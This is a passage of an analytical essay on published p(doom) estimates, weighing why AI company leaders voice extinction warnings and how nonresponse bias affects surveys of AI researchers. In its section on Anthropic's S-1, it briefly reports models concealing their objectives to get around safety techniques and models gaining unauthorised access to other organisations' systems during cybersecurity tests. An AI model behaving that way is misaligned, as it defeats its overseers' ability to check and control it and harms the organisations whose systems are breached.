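Any average also depends on who chooses not to give a figure. Using the midpoints of Amodei's and Musk's ranges, the three people in the table who gave numbers average about 11%. If Altman, Hassabis and Pichai all privately believe 2%, the average for the six is about 6%. If they all believe 30%, it is about 20%. An answer of "above zero" is compatible with either belief and gives journalists very little to put in a headline.

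Leaders of the same company can also disagree. Benjamin Mann, another of Anthropic's founders, gave a range of 0–10% in July 2025. If Anthropic had settled on an alarming number for commercial reasons, its founders would probably have given more similar estimates.

### Signing without a number

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had all acknowledged the danger in May 2023 by signing the Statement on AI Risk. The statement, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, was a one-sentence call to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence instead of a longer letter so that more people could agree with it. More than 100 professors of AI were among the first signatories.

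The statement contains no probability, deadline or policy. Someone who put the risk at only 0.1% could still sign it, because a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths, enough to make the risk a global priority. A signature therefore shows little more than that the signatory's p(doom) is not practically zero. Company leaders also gave up little by signing, because their main rivals signed at the same time and nobody had to promise to build anything more slowly.

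Critics soon suggested that the companies had signed for publicity or to influence regulation. They pointed out that signatories were still paying for AI research, and that AI companies benefit when people think the technology is more advanced than it is. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru objected to hearing about rogue AI from people who had put billions of dollars into these companies. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and named bias, misinformation and cyberattacks as other urgent ones. His reply answers the complaint that extinction is the wrong priority but doesn't address the companies' motives.

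### Why a leader might warn

The compilation *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks everyone who builds or funds the AI systems in question, describing the mark as an observation about professional constraints, not an accusation of dishonesty. Readers still have to work out whether those constraints push a person's estimate up or down.

Advertising would push the number up. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) makes the best case for this explanation. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that companies seeking enormous valuations need to sell enormously powerful technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause extinction. Prominent people gave similar warnings in an open letter in March 2023, and investors have since put hundreds of billions of dollars into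 AI, so the warnings have evidently not scared investors away.

Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Commercials of this kind show AI organising book clubs and writing fan letters. This suggests that fear doesn't sell AI to the public, since companies would presumably use it in their advertisements if it did. Fear could instead be a sales pitch to investors, who care more about how powerful the technology will become, but Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that Anthropic plays down the danger quite a lot in its S-1 to sound like a normal company. An S-1 is the prospectus that a company files with US regulators before first selling shares to the public, so it would be an obvious place for such a pitch.

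The timing of the warnings is less informative. They grew much louder in September 2026, weeks before a stock market listing that Axios said could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. But AI had also improved dramatically over the previous year, which would have alarmed a sincere person too.

Another theory is that leaders talk about extinction to draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) argues that leaders who present a choice between apocalypse and redemption are asking people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. If distraction were the aim, leaders should say little about more immediate problems. But Amodei has warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, and Anthropic has published data suggesting that uneven use of AI could worsen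 inequality. The company also refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by directing federal agencies to stop using its technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

Anthropic is therefore a poor example of deliberate distraction, although news coverage of extinction may still displace other subjects unintentionally. The warnings about jobs fit the advertising theory better, since investors can also read them as a sign of how much paid work the product might replace.

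The most popular theory is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, often so that smaller rivals can't compete. A safety rule that costs every developer $20 million a year takes 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in sales and 20% from one with $100 million. A large company might welcome such a rule despite the cost. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, argues that letting the people who build AI decide how to govern it is a more immediate danger than the machines.

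Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called a plan that Amodei published in November 2026 "regulatory capture". Amodei had proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. These rules would restrict Anthropic too, which counts somewhat against Sacks's charge. But a compulsory wait could protect whichever company is ahead when it begins, and Anthropic can afford evaluators more easily than a new company can.

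A better test would be whether Anthropic accepts restrictions that its rivals escape. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that the company will accept the evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. That condition could reflect self-interest or an honest judgement that one company slowing down alone would lose its position without making the world much safer, so the test doesn't settle the matter.

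Warnings may also help with hiring. A researcher who fears AI might refuse to work for someone who laughs at the idea but agree to work for someone who puts the risk at 25% and promises to be careful. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists losing key staff as a risk. A larger share of Anthropic's workforce than of OpenAI's or Google's signed the July 2026 letter on slowing AI development, as we would expect if warnings attract worried staff. But a leader who gave the number sincerely would attract the same people. Hiring them can also backfire, as Jacob Coxon's public resignation showed.

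Finally, leaders may believe what they say. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, David Karpf (2026) is scathing about AI safety, but he thinks insiders' warnings are more than marketing hype and that they really are convinced their technology might end humanity. He objects that their conviction gives nobody else a reason to share it, particularly since nearly everyone in AI safety belongs to the same rationalist community. On this account, the leaders' estimates could be sincere but wrong.

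### What leaders said before they had companies

In October 2026, Alexander argued that the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture are all clearly false. He first pointed to experts who have no company to promote, citing a 2024 survey in which 72% of AI researchers wanted safety research to get more priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, are very worried, and neither now works for a major AI company. LeCun is not worried, and he is the only one of the three who runs a company, which Alexander values at $3 billion.

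More than half of the researchers in that survey gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, so Amodei's 10–25% is an ordinary answer among people with much less to gain from it. Participants at the 2008 Oxford conference were also estimating the chance of extinction from superintelligent AI before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic existed. AI companies therefore did not invent the danger as a marketing device, although their publicity may since have persuaded some independent experts to take it more seriously.

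Alexander also argues that the leaders were giving the same warnings before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, when he was not working in the technology industry, Amodei took part in a strategy debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, where he discussed the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety, and that he hoped companies could cooperate to prevent it.

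That year Amodei also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body resembling NATO. In Hedley's account, which Alexander quotes from The New Yorker, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, did not see how this would help the company beat its competitors and kept asking how it could raise more money and win. If Hedley remembers correctly, at least one senior executive saw no commercial advantage in the kind of cooperation that critics now call a scheme to make money.

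Other leaders have similar histories. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a range of 5–50% in a 2011 interview, when the company was about a year old. In February 2015, ten months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

This record makes it very unlikely that the leaders made up their fears to sell a product, but it is weaker evidence about the numbers they give now. A person could have been sincerely worried since 2013 and still describe the danger more vividly when it suits the company. If owning an AI company usually had that effect, leaders should sound more alarmed after founding one, but Altman went the other way, from "probably the greatest threat" to "above zero". He may have become more optimistic or learned to be careful. Ownership also does not easily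 explain LeCun's view, because he was dismissing the risk before he had a company of his own, though Meta was already paying him to work on AI.

Alexander's last argument is that the supposed plots would be "incredibly dumb". A company that persuaded voters its product might kill them would be taking a large risk to win slightly more favourable rules. Events since September 2026 give this some support. After Coxon's resignation, Axios reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and was calling senators to a briefing on AI's dangers.

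However, companies do sometimes adopt bad strategies, and a warning could benefit one company while harming the industry. If Anthropic becomes known as the careful developer, it might win customers and staff from OpenAI even as the public turns against AI. Company leaders can also sincerely believe their warnings and still profit from them, so the argument has little force against Serazio, who thinks the warnings are part of the sales pitch whether or not anybody intends them to be.

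People who allege a corporate plot may have interests of their own. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) argues that industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated have been spreading the accusation. Johnston concedes that well-funded groups are also campaigning to publicise AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism. Neither side's funding shows whether its account of Amodei's motives is correct.

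### Founders who fear what they build

The strongest reason to doubt that the leaders are sincere is that they keep building AI. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, says it is natural to ask whether people are some kind of death cult if they think superintelligence might destroy the world within three years and are still working on it at full speed. He was replying to another essay by Alexander, which opposed the idea that worried employees should immediately quit and raise the alarm.

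Alexander wanted to allow for a different plan, in which the more careful companies would build powerful AI as quickly as they could, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin thinks this is much the same as openly trying to dominate, because in both cases people decide that AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys, and conclude that they should speed up.

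The reasoning is at least coherent, and some founders used it in private. A lawsuit between Musk and OpenAI made public an email that Altman sent Musk in May 2015. Altman wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI did not yet exist, so he had no investors in it to impress.

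Such founders differ from other worried people in how they judge their own influence. Suppose three researchers all put the risk at 20% if they do nothing. One thinks that founding a careful company would cut it to 17%, another that it would make no difference, and the third that one more competitor would raise it to 22%. Only the first has a safety reason to start a company. A reporter who later interviews this person will find someone building a technology that they think has a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe. Their decision follows from a belief about competition that may be right or wrong, even though it sounds like hypocrisy or salesmanship.

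The people most pessimistic about AI probably don't found AI companies, and they may also stay out of safety research. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% can start a company with a clear conscience, and so can someone who puts it at 20% but expects to reduce it. None of the leaders in the table gave more than 25%. This self-selection alone makes company leaders a poor sample of informed opinion, even if they are all honest.

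Founders may also be especially likely to overestimate how much good they can do. Suppose ten researchers judge whether a new company would make the world safer, when in truth it would make no difference. Some will guess too high and some too low, and those who guess highest will be the most likely to start the company. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call a closely related problem the unilateralist's curse. Founders can make this mistake without being greedy, although the prospect of great wealth presumably makes it easier to believe that their company is good for humanity.

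Competition then selects among the companies. In its S-1, Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). In Mowshowitz's reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. A chief executive who stopped development because of a 25% risk would probably soon no longer head a leading AI company, and reporters would have less reason to ask for their p(doom).

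### Warnings in court and in a prospectus

Talking about the danger has recently become legally riskier. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under antitrust law. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs argue customers would get less for their money if the companies jointly held back progress. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter, signed by high-ranking employees at several companies, as evidence that the coordination started earlier.

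The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety or asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei could therefore repeat his 25% estimate without strengthening their case. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, himself warned that AI "could kill us all" if for-profit companies control safety through private agreements.

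A second lawsuit makes leaders' warnings a greater legal risk to their companies. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite leaders' own statements that AI could threaten humanity. A company whose chief executive has said 25% will struggle to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen a disaster, so "above zero" is a safer answer. But playing down the risk does not prevent a lawsuit, since Meta is also a defendant even though LeCun dismissed the risk for years while he worked there.

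The lawsuits mean that a worried leader risks being sued both for agreeing with competitors to slow down and for warning of disaster while continuing to develop AI. Saying less reduces both risks, so leaders now have a reason to understate their p(doom) that hardly existed when Amodei gave his figure in 2025.

US rules, however, require a company that wants to sell shares to tell investors what might go wrong. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how lawyers for Anthropic and OpenAI would handle the possibility of ending civilisation as a risk factor. Anthropic's filing became public on 26 October. Ortutay counts 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. By Mills's figures, Anthropic's risk factors run to 69,800 words, more than four times as many as in Meta's filing.

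Anthropic's S-1 warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. Nolan highlights a passage saying that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make it harder for the company to measure whether they are behaving as intended. Anthropic also cautions that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Mills adds that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, though the company found no evidence they were pursuing goals of their own.

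Mills calls the risk factors in Anthropic's filing the wildest in the history of stock market listings, while Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Both descriptions can be accurate, because lawyers have good reason to list every danger but no reason to make it vivid. Shareholders may sue over a danger that the company left out, and Anthropic could hardly omit one that its chief executive had discussed on stage. The passages that Nolan and Mills quote state that a catastrophe "could" happen but give no probability.

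The risk of extinction should also barely affect the price investors are willing to pay for shares, because if everyone dies, a shareholder in Anthropic ends up no worse off than someone who kept their money in a bank. A disaster that killed thousands of people but left the courts working would be much worse for the share price, because the company would face lawsuits, new laws and perhaps nationalisation. Investors therefore give leaders a stronger reason to keep quiet about survivable accidents than about extinction.

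If either lawsuit gets far enough for a court to order the companies to hand over internal documents, it may become easier to judge whether leaders believe the numbers they give. Messages in which executives laughed at their own warnings would be strong evidence for the cynical theories. If they sounded more frightened in private than in public, that would suggest the published figures are too low.

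## Who answers surveys of AI researchers

Company leaders choose whether to state a p(doom) in public, while reporters never ask most researchers for theirs. An anonymous survey can collect estimates from thousands of these researchers, but only from those who reply.

### An early survey

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran one of the first such surveys in 2012 and 2013, and published it in 2016 as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They invited attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Respondents had to assume that machines would one day do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and then divide a probability of 100% among five possible effects on humanity, the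 worst being an existential catastrophe.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI conferences | 111 | 72 (65%) | 24% |
| Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 88 | 43 (49%) | 18% |
| Most-cited authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 8% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 6% |

The groups that replied more often also gave higher estimates. This could be because an interest in advanced AI makes people both more worried and more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it, though four groups are too few to establish a pattern. The uneven response raised the combined mean, which was 18%. People from the conferences were 36% of those invited but 68% of those who replied. If each group had been weighted by the number of people invited, the mean would have been about 12%. That figure still depends on a rather arbitrary list of invitees,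 nearly half of whom belonged to one national association.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, refused to take part because he considered the questionnaire biased. The average therefore excludes his estimate, which would presumably have been close to zero. To find out whether non-respondents thought differently, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them and pressed them to answer. Only three did, far too few to estimate what several hundred people believed.

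### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

Katja Grace's research project, AI Impacts, ran a much larger survey, the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. ESPAI produced the median of 5% for AI researchers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all of that year's questions were identical to the earlier ones, so the rounds are fairly easy to compare.

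Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone they could find who had published in 2022 at one of six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. This rule is transparent, and because organisers don't decide who is an expert, they can't favour people they know. But it leaves out engineers whose employers keep their work secret, as well as philosophers and social scientists who study AI but publish elsewhere.

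| Stage of the 2023 survey | People | Share of working addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Names collected from publications | about 21,800 | |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 | |
| Working addresses | 18,459 | 100% |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 | 18% |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 | 15% |
| Finished | 2,650 | 14% |

The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. In a pilot, the organisers offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered everyone $50 for the questionnaire, which took about 16 minutes. They also sent at least four reminders.

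Paying people and keeping the topic vague should both weaken the link between opinion and participation, because payment gives people with no interest in extinction a reason to take part, and a vague topic gives people alarmed by it no special reason to. The Harvard audience, by contrast, had chosen to hear about the risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median answer before the talk was ten times the researchers', on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The populations, the date and some of the wording also differed, so the whole gap can't be attributed to self-selection.

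### Four questions about catastrophe

Everyone in the 2023 survey estimated how likely it was that the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". High-level machine intelligence means unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person then received one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half the respondents got the general version, and a quarter got each of the others.

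| Question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

This random allocation is why some of the samples look small. In an October 2025 reply to critics on the AI Impacts blog, Grace explained that only 655 people answered the question about the next 100 years because the others had received a different version. Of the people who answered any question, 97% answered one type of question that mentioned extinction and 95% answered the other.

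The answers are not entirely coherent. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet people asked about loss of control gave a mean 3.2 percentage points higher than those asked about AI in general, and a median twice as high. With samples this large, chance alone would produce a difference in means this large less than one time in a hundred. Naming a specific cause probably made the event easier to imagine.

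Grace argues that if people see a 5% chance of catastrophe within 100 years, they must see at least a 5% chance of it ever happening. That is valid for any one person. But applied to the 10% figure for loss of control, the same reasoning would imply that researchers put the total risk at 10% or more, when those who were asked about the total risk gave a median of 5%.

The format of the question also affected the answers. The mean was 9% when respondents divided 100% among five outcomes, and 14–19% when the same pool of people gave a single probability. Having to leave room for good and neutral outcomes may have lowered some of the highest answers. A journalist can therefore accurately report a mean as low as 9% or as high as 19%.

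The median hardly moved, partly because respondents tend to give round numbers. On the question with five outcomes, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more. If most of the middle group wrote exactly 5%, as seems likely, then the respondents at the 45th and 60th percentiles gave the same answer. The median would stay at 5% through quite large changes in opinion, then drop suddenly once more than half the respondents answered below 5%.

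Some of the reassuring comparisons between groups are less informative than they look. The median answer for extinction or disempowerment was 5% among both academics and people in industry, but the medians could have been the same even if 51% of one group and 70% of the other had answered 5% or more.

Researchers can also mean different things by the same number. Grace acknowledges that respondents may have put much of their probability on severe disempowerment or another disaster rather than literal extinction, since some mentioned such outcomes in their written comments. Summarizing the survey result as "a 5% chance of human extinction" is therefore misleading, even if every respondent was sincere.

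### What the checks rule out

Critics of the survey have suggested that people who thought its questions about extinction were silly gave up partway through. That can't have made much difference in 2023, because 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. Grace calculates that even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least concerned, the median answer would still have been 5%.

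The 2022 round is harder to defend on this point because only 536 of its 738 respondents (73%) finished, according to the 2025 journal version by Grace and colleagues. If everyone who dropped out had been less worried than everyone who finished, the median for all 738 would have been the 31st percentile of the finishers' answers, which might well have been below 5%. That is an extreme assumption, and the 2023 round had the same median with far fewer dropouts.

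Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned human extinction, so many of them probably left before reaching it. If all 492 would have given less than 5%, the share giving 5% or more would fall from 58% to about 49%, just low enough to pull the median below 5%. Under any realistic assumption about who left, the median would stay at 5% or higher.

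The organisers then used public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents to compare the two groups by sex, region, citations, the year they began their doctorates, and whether they worked in industry. Women were 66% as likely to respond as the average invitee, people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. Industry researchers were the least likely to respond. The $50 payment may be part of the reason, since it is worth more to a doctoral student than to a well-paid engineer.

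These differences probably had little effect on the estimates. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people contacted. Even if the share giving at least 5% were 20 points lower among women than among men, weighting women's answers to match their share of those contacted would lower the overall share by less than one point. Correcting for region would raise the estimates, because respondents who did their undergraduate studies in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who did so in Europe or North America.

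Members of the AI safety community were probably keener than others to take part, and a few wrote to the organisers to check that interested colleagues had been invited. But almost anyone in that community would say they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% of respondents said so. That low share, together with the 5% median among respondents who had thought little about the subject, makes it very unlikely that the community's members produced the result.

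Other answers also suggest that the sample was not full of worried activists. In 2023, 68% of respondents considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Asked what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose faster progress and 35% chose slower. And 55% thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research.

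In a separate 2023 poll by the Generation Lab, a polling firm, 72% of 216 computer science professors were also at least somewhat optimistic about where AI would end up. People can be optimistic overall and still take the possibility of catastrophe seriously. Among the ESPAI respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one.

None of this shows how the other 82% of invitees, who never opened the survey, would have answered. The completion rate covers only people who started, and the comparison of sex and region can't detect differences of opinion within each group. Someone who has barely thought about extinction may still ignore an email about the future of AI because they are tired of hype. If such people would also give low estimates, the median among respondents who had thought little about the subject would be too high as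 well.

Expert surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns. It's not obvious whether this would raise or lower estimates of the risk. A person who expects AI to become extremely powerful may both hope for a cure for cancer and fear a catastrophe, whereas someone who thinks progress will soon stall has little reason to do either.

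### People who refuse on principle

In the 2024 round, Grace included a link where people could explain why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 did, and 2 of them, like Dreyfus, gave reasons connected with their opinions. They didn't want to encourage campaigns to slow AI down, or to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems.

Grace suggests that perhaps 10% of non-respondents skip the survey for reasons like these, though she thinks the figure is lower and says the effect would be small either way. The 2023 figures support her. Suppose that 10% of non-respondents were objectors who would all have given less than 5%, and that the other non-respondents had the same views as the respondents. The share of all invitees giving at least 5% would then be 53% instead of 58%, and the median would still be 5%. The median would fall below 5% only if objectors made up more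 than about 16% of non-respondents.

Two out of 12 is 17%, which is uncomfortably close, but a dozen people are too few to estimate the motives of more than 15,000. Someone who writes that they have no time may also be expressing an opinion about the subject, since they might have found 16 minutes for one they considered important.

Grace says the organisers could do more to measure the bias, for instance by paying some people much more than $50 and seeing whether their answers differ. They could also compare people who answered the first email with those who needed four reminders. If the late respondents were less worried, people who never answered would probably be even less worried. Survey researchers often use this method, although people who never answer may not resemble those who answer late.

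In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues put a similar question to people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences that ESPAI used in its first two rounds. About 20% of those invited took part, and their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* mentions this figure next to its own 5%. AI Impacts had also found 5% in 2016, so a steady rise in concern can't explain the difference. Rounding could exaggerate the difference, but the two surveys may also have attracted different people.

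### Who runs the survey and who pays for it

Grace works on existential risk, and critics suspect this influenced who answered. The 2023 invitation named AI Impacts, the University of Oxford and the University of Bonn, and linked to earlier surveys. A recipient who recognised the names could have guessed the questionnaire would ask about catastrophe.

In 2022 Grace tried several combinations of logos on the invitation, including those of Oxford, AI Impacts and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. All the combinations produced response rates of 8–9% before reminders. She admits that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. A logo could also bias the answers without changing the response rate, if it attracted worried people and put off the same number of sceptics. To detect this, the organisers would have to compare the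 estimates from each version.

A better reply is that the median was also 5% in 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts, and it hasn't risen since then even though more researchers probably now recognize the name.

Open Philanthropy paid for the survey, and the journal version also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a funder. Both fund work on existential risk. Grace says such funding has been easy to get, so she has little need to please anyone. Much of the survey's funding went to respondents, and she says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on reducing nonresponse bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it.

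That is a good rebuttal to the charge that the organisers rigged the results. However, funders can influence what the public learns without changing anyone's answers, by paying for some questions and not others. A donor concerned about discrimination might have asked thousands of researchers how likely AI is to make hiring less fair, and newspapers could have reported that figure instead.

The survey's 15% response rate, though low, is respectable for a large online survey. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 online surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. But an ordinary response rate doesn't prevent bias if people's opinions affect whether they answer, and other surveys have the same weakness.

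### An error in the preprint

Some figures in the January 2024 preprint cannot all be correct. In an appendix, Grace and colleagues compare people who had thought a lot or a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines with people who had thought about them little or very little. The medians come from a separate table there.

| Long-run effect of advanced AI | Had thought little | Had thought a lot |
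|---|---|---|
| Gave more than 10% to extremely good | 68% | 41% |
| Median for extremely good | 10% | 15% |
| Gave more than 10% to extremely bad | 34% | 71% |
| Median for extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

If 71% of a group gave more than 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, not 5%. The median for an extremely good outcome also can't be 15% if only 41% gave more than 10%. The 68% doesn't fit its median of 10% either, unless it includes people who gave exactly 10%.

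The 71% also clashes with the result for the whole sample, in which 38% of respondents, or about 1,020 people, gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. The percentages in the table already account for about 1,000 of them, which would leave only about 20 among the roughly 970 people who had thought about the subject a moderate amount. It is hard to believe that 2% of this middle group were worried, compared with 34% of those who had thought less and 71% of those who had thought more.

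The most likely explanation is that someone swapped the two percentages reported for people who had thought a lot. If so, 71% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely good outcome, and 41% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad one. Both figures would then fit the medians, and the share of worried people in the middle group would be about 37%, between the shares for the other two groups.

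If the figures were swapped, people who had thought a lot about the subject were only slightly more likely to be worried than those who had thought little (41% against 34%), rather than twice as likely. Their median answer to the separate questions about extinction and disempowerment was also higher, at 9% compared with 5%. In the journal version, Grace and colleagues still write that people who had thought more gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, which is true with or without the swap. The overall median of 5% doesn't depend on the faulty figures.

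The anonymised answers are public, and AI Impacts released open-source code for a reanalysis in December 2024, so anyone can recalculate the percentages. Until someone does, the 71% figure is poor evidence that learning about AI makes researchers afraid of it.

### Later rounds

The 2024 round had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had 2,778. The response rate also seems to have fallen. Grace mentions that only a handful of people, out of tens of thousands, used the link for explaining a refusal. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000 people, fewer than 8% took part, about half the 2023 rate.

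The 2023 and 2024 results can be compared only on the same version of the question. In 2023, 51% of those asked about loss of control gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, compared with 41% of those asked about the next 100 years. More than half the 2024 respondents gave at least 10%, which is not enough to show that concern had grown. If participation really halved, the results could also have changed because different people answered, even if no one changed their mind.

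Newer surveys have the same problem. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half the researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). In 2023, only 35% of ESPAI respondents preferred slower progress. Three years of rapid progress may well have changed people's minds, but the questions also differed. ESPAI asked what speed of AI progress in general would make respondents most optimistic, and someone could want to restrain the leading companies while hoping that medical AI speeds up.

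### When nobody mentions extinction

Cian O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to describe the risks of AI in their own words, and only about 3% named existential risk. Some readers have treated this result as refuting ESPAI, in which 58% of researchers gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

Grace has criticised the survey's methods. About 4% of the people invited responded, compared with 15% for ESPAI in 2023. She also says that O'Donovan and colleagues did not make clear how they chose whom to invite, did not report any attempt to reduce or measure nonresponse bias, and apparently excluded 20% of the completed questionnaires. Grace runs ESPAI, the rival survey, but her complaints are reasonable. A reader who discounts ESPAI because of its response rate has at least as much reason to discount this survey.

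However, the two surveys measured different things, which could explain the difference without nonresponse. An open question shows what people think of first or consider most worth mentioning, while a closed question shows what they say about a subject once somebody else has raised it.

Open and closed survey questions can produce very different figures from the same researchers, and both figures can be correct. Suppose 100 researchers are surveyed. If asked for the chance of an extremely bad outcome, 58 would say 5% or more. If asked to name the AI risk that concerns them most, only three would name extinction, because the other 55 of those 58 are more concerned about something more likely or more immediate, such as fake videos or job losses. The closed question would give a figure of 58%, and the open question would give 3%.

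In the 2023 ESPAI, 86% of respondents who rated a list of possible problems said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals ranked seventh out of eleven by level of concern. Many of the researchers who gave a 5% chance of disaster would therefore probably have written about misinformation if O'Donovan and colleagues had asked them.

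Political pollsters know this effect well. After the 2008 US presidential election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. When the economy was on a list of possible answers, 58% chose it, while 35% of those who had to think of their own answer mentioned it. The gap is likely to be larger for a subject that people rarely discuss at work or that might make them look foolish.

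A sceptic could reply that researchers who really believed there was a 5% chance of everyone dying would surely write that risk down first. On this view, many of them produce 5% on the spot because they are asked for a number, and would not act on it. The inconsistent answers about loss of control support this to some extent, as does an experiment in which members of the public gave far lower estimates when asked for odds instead of percentages.

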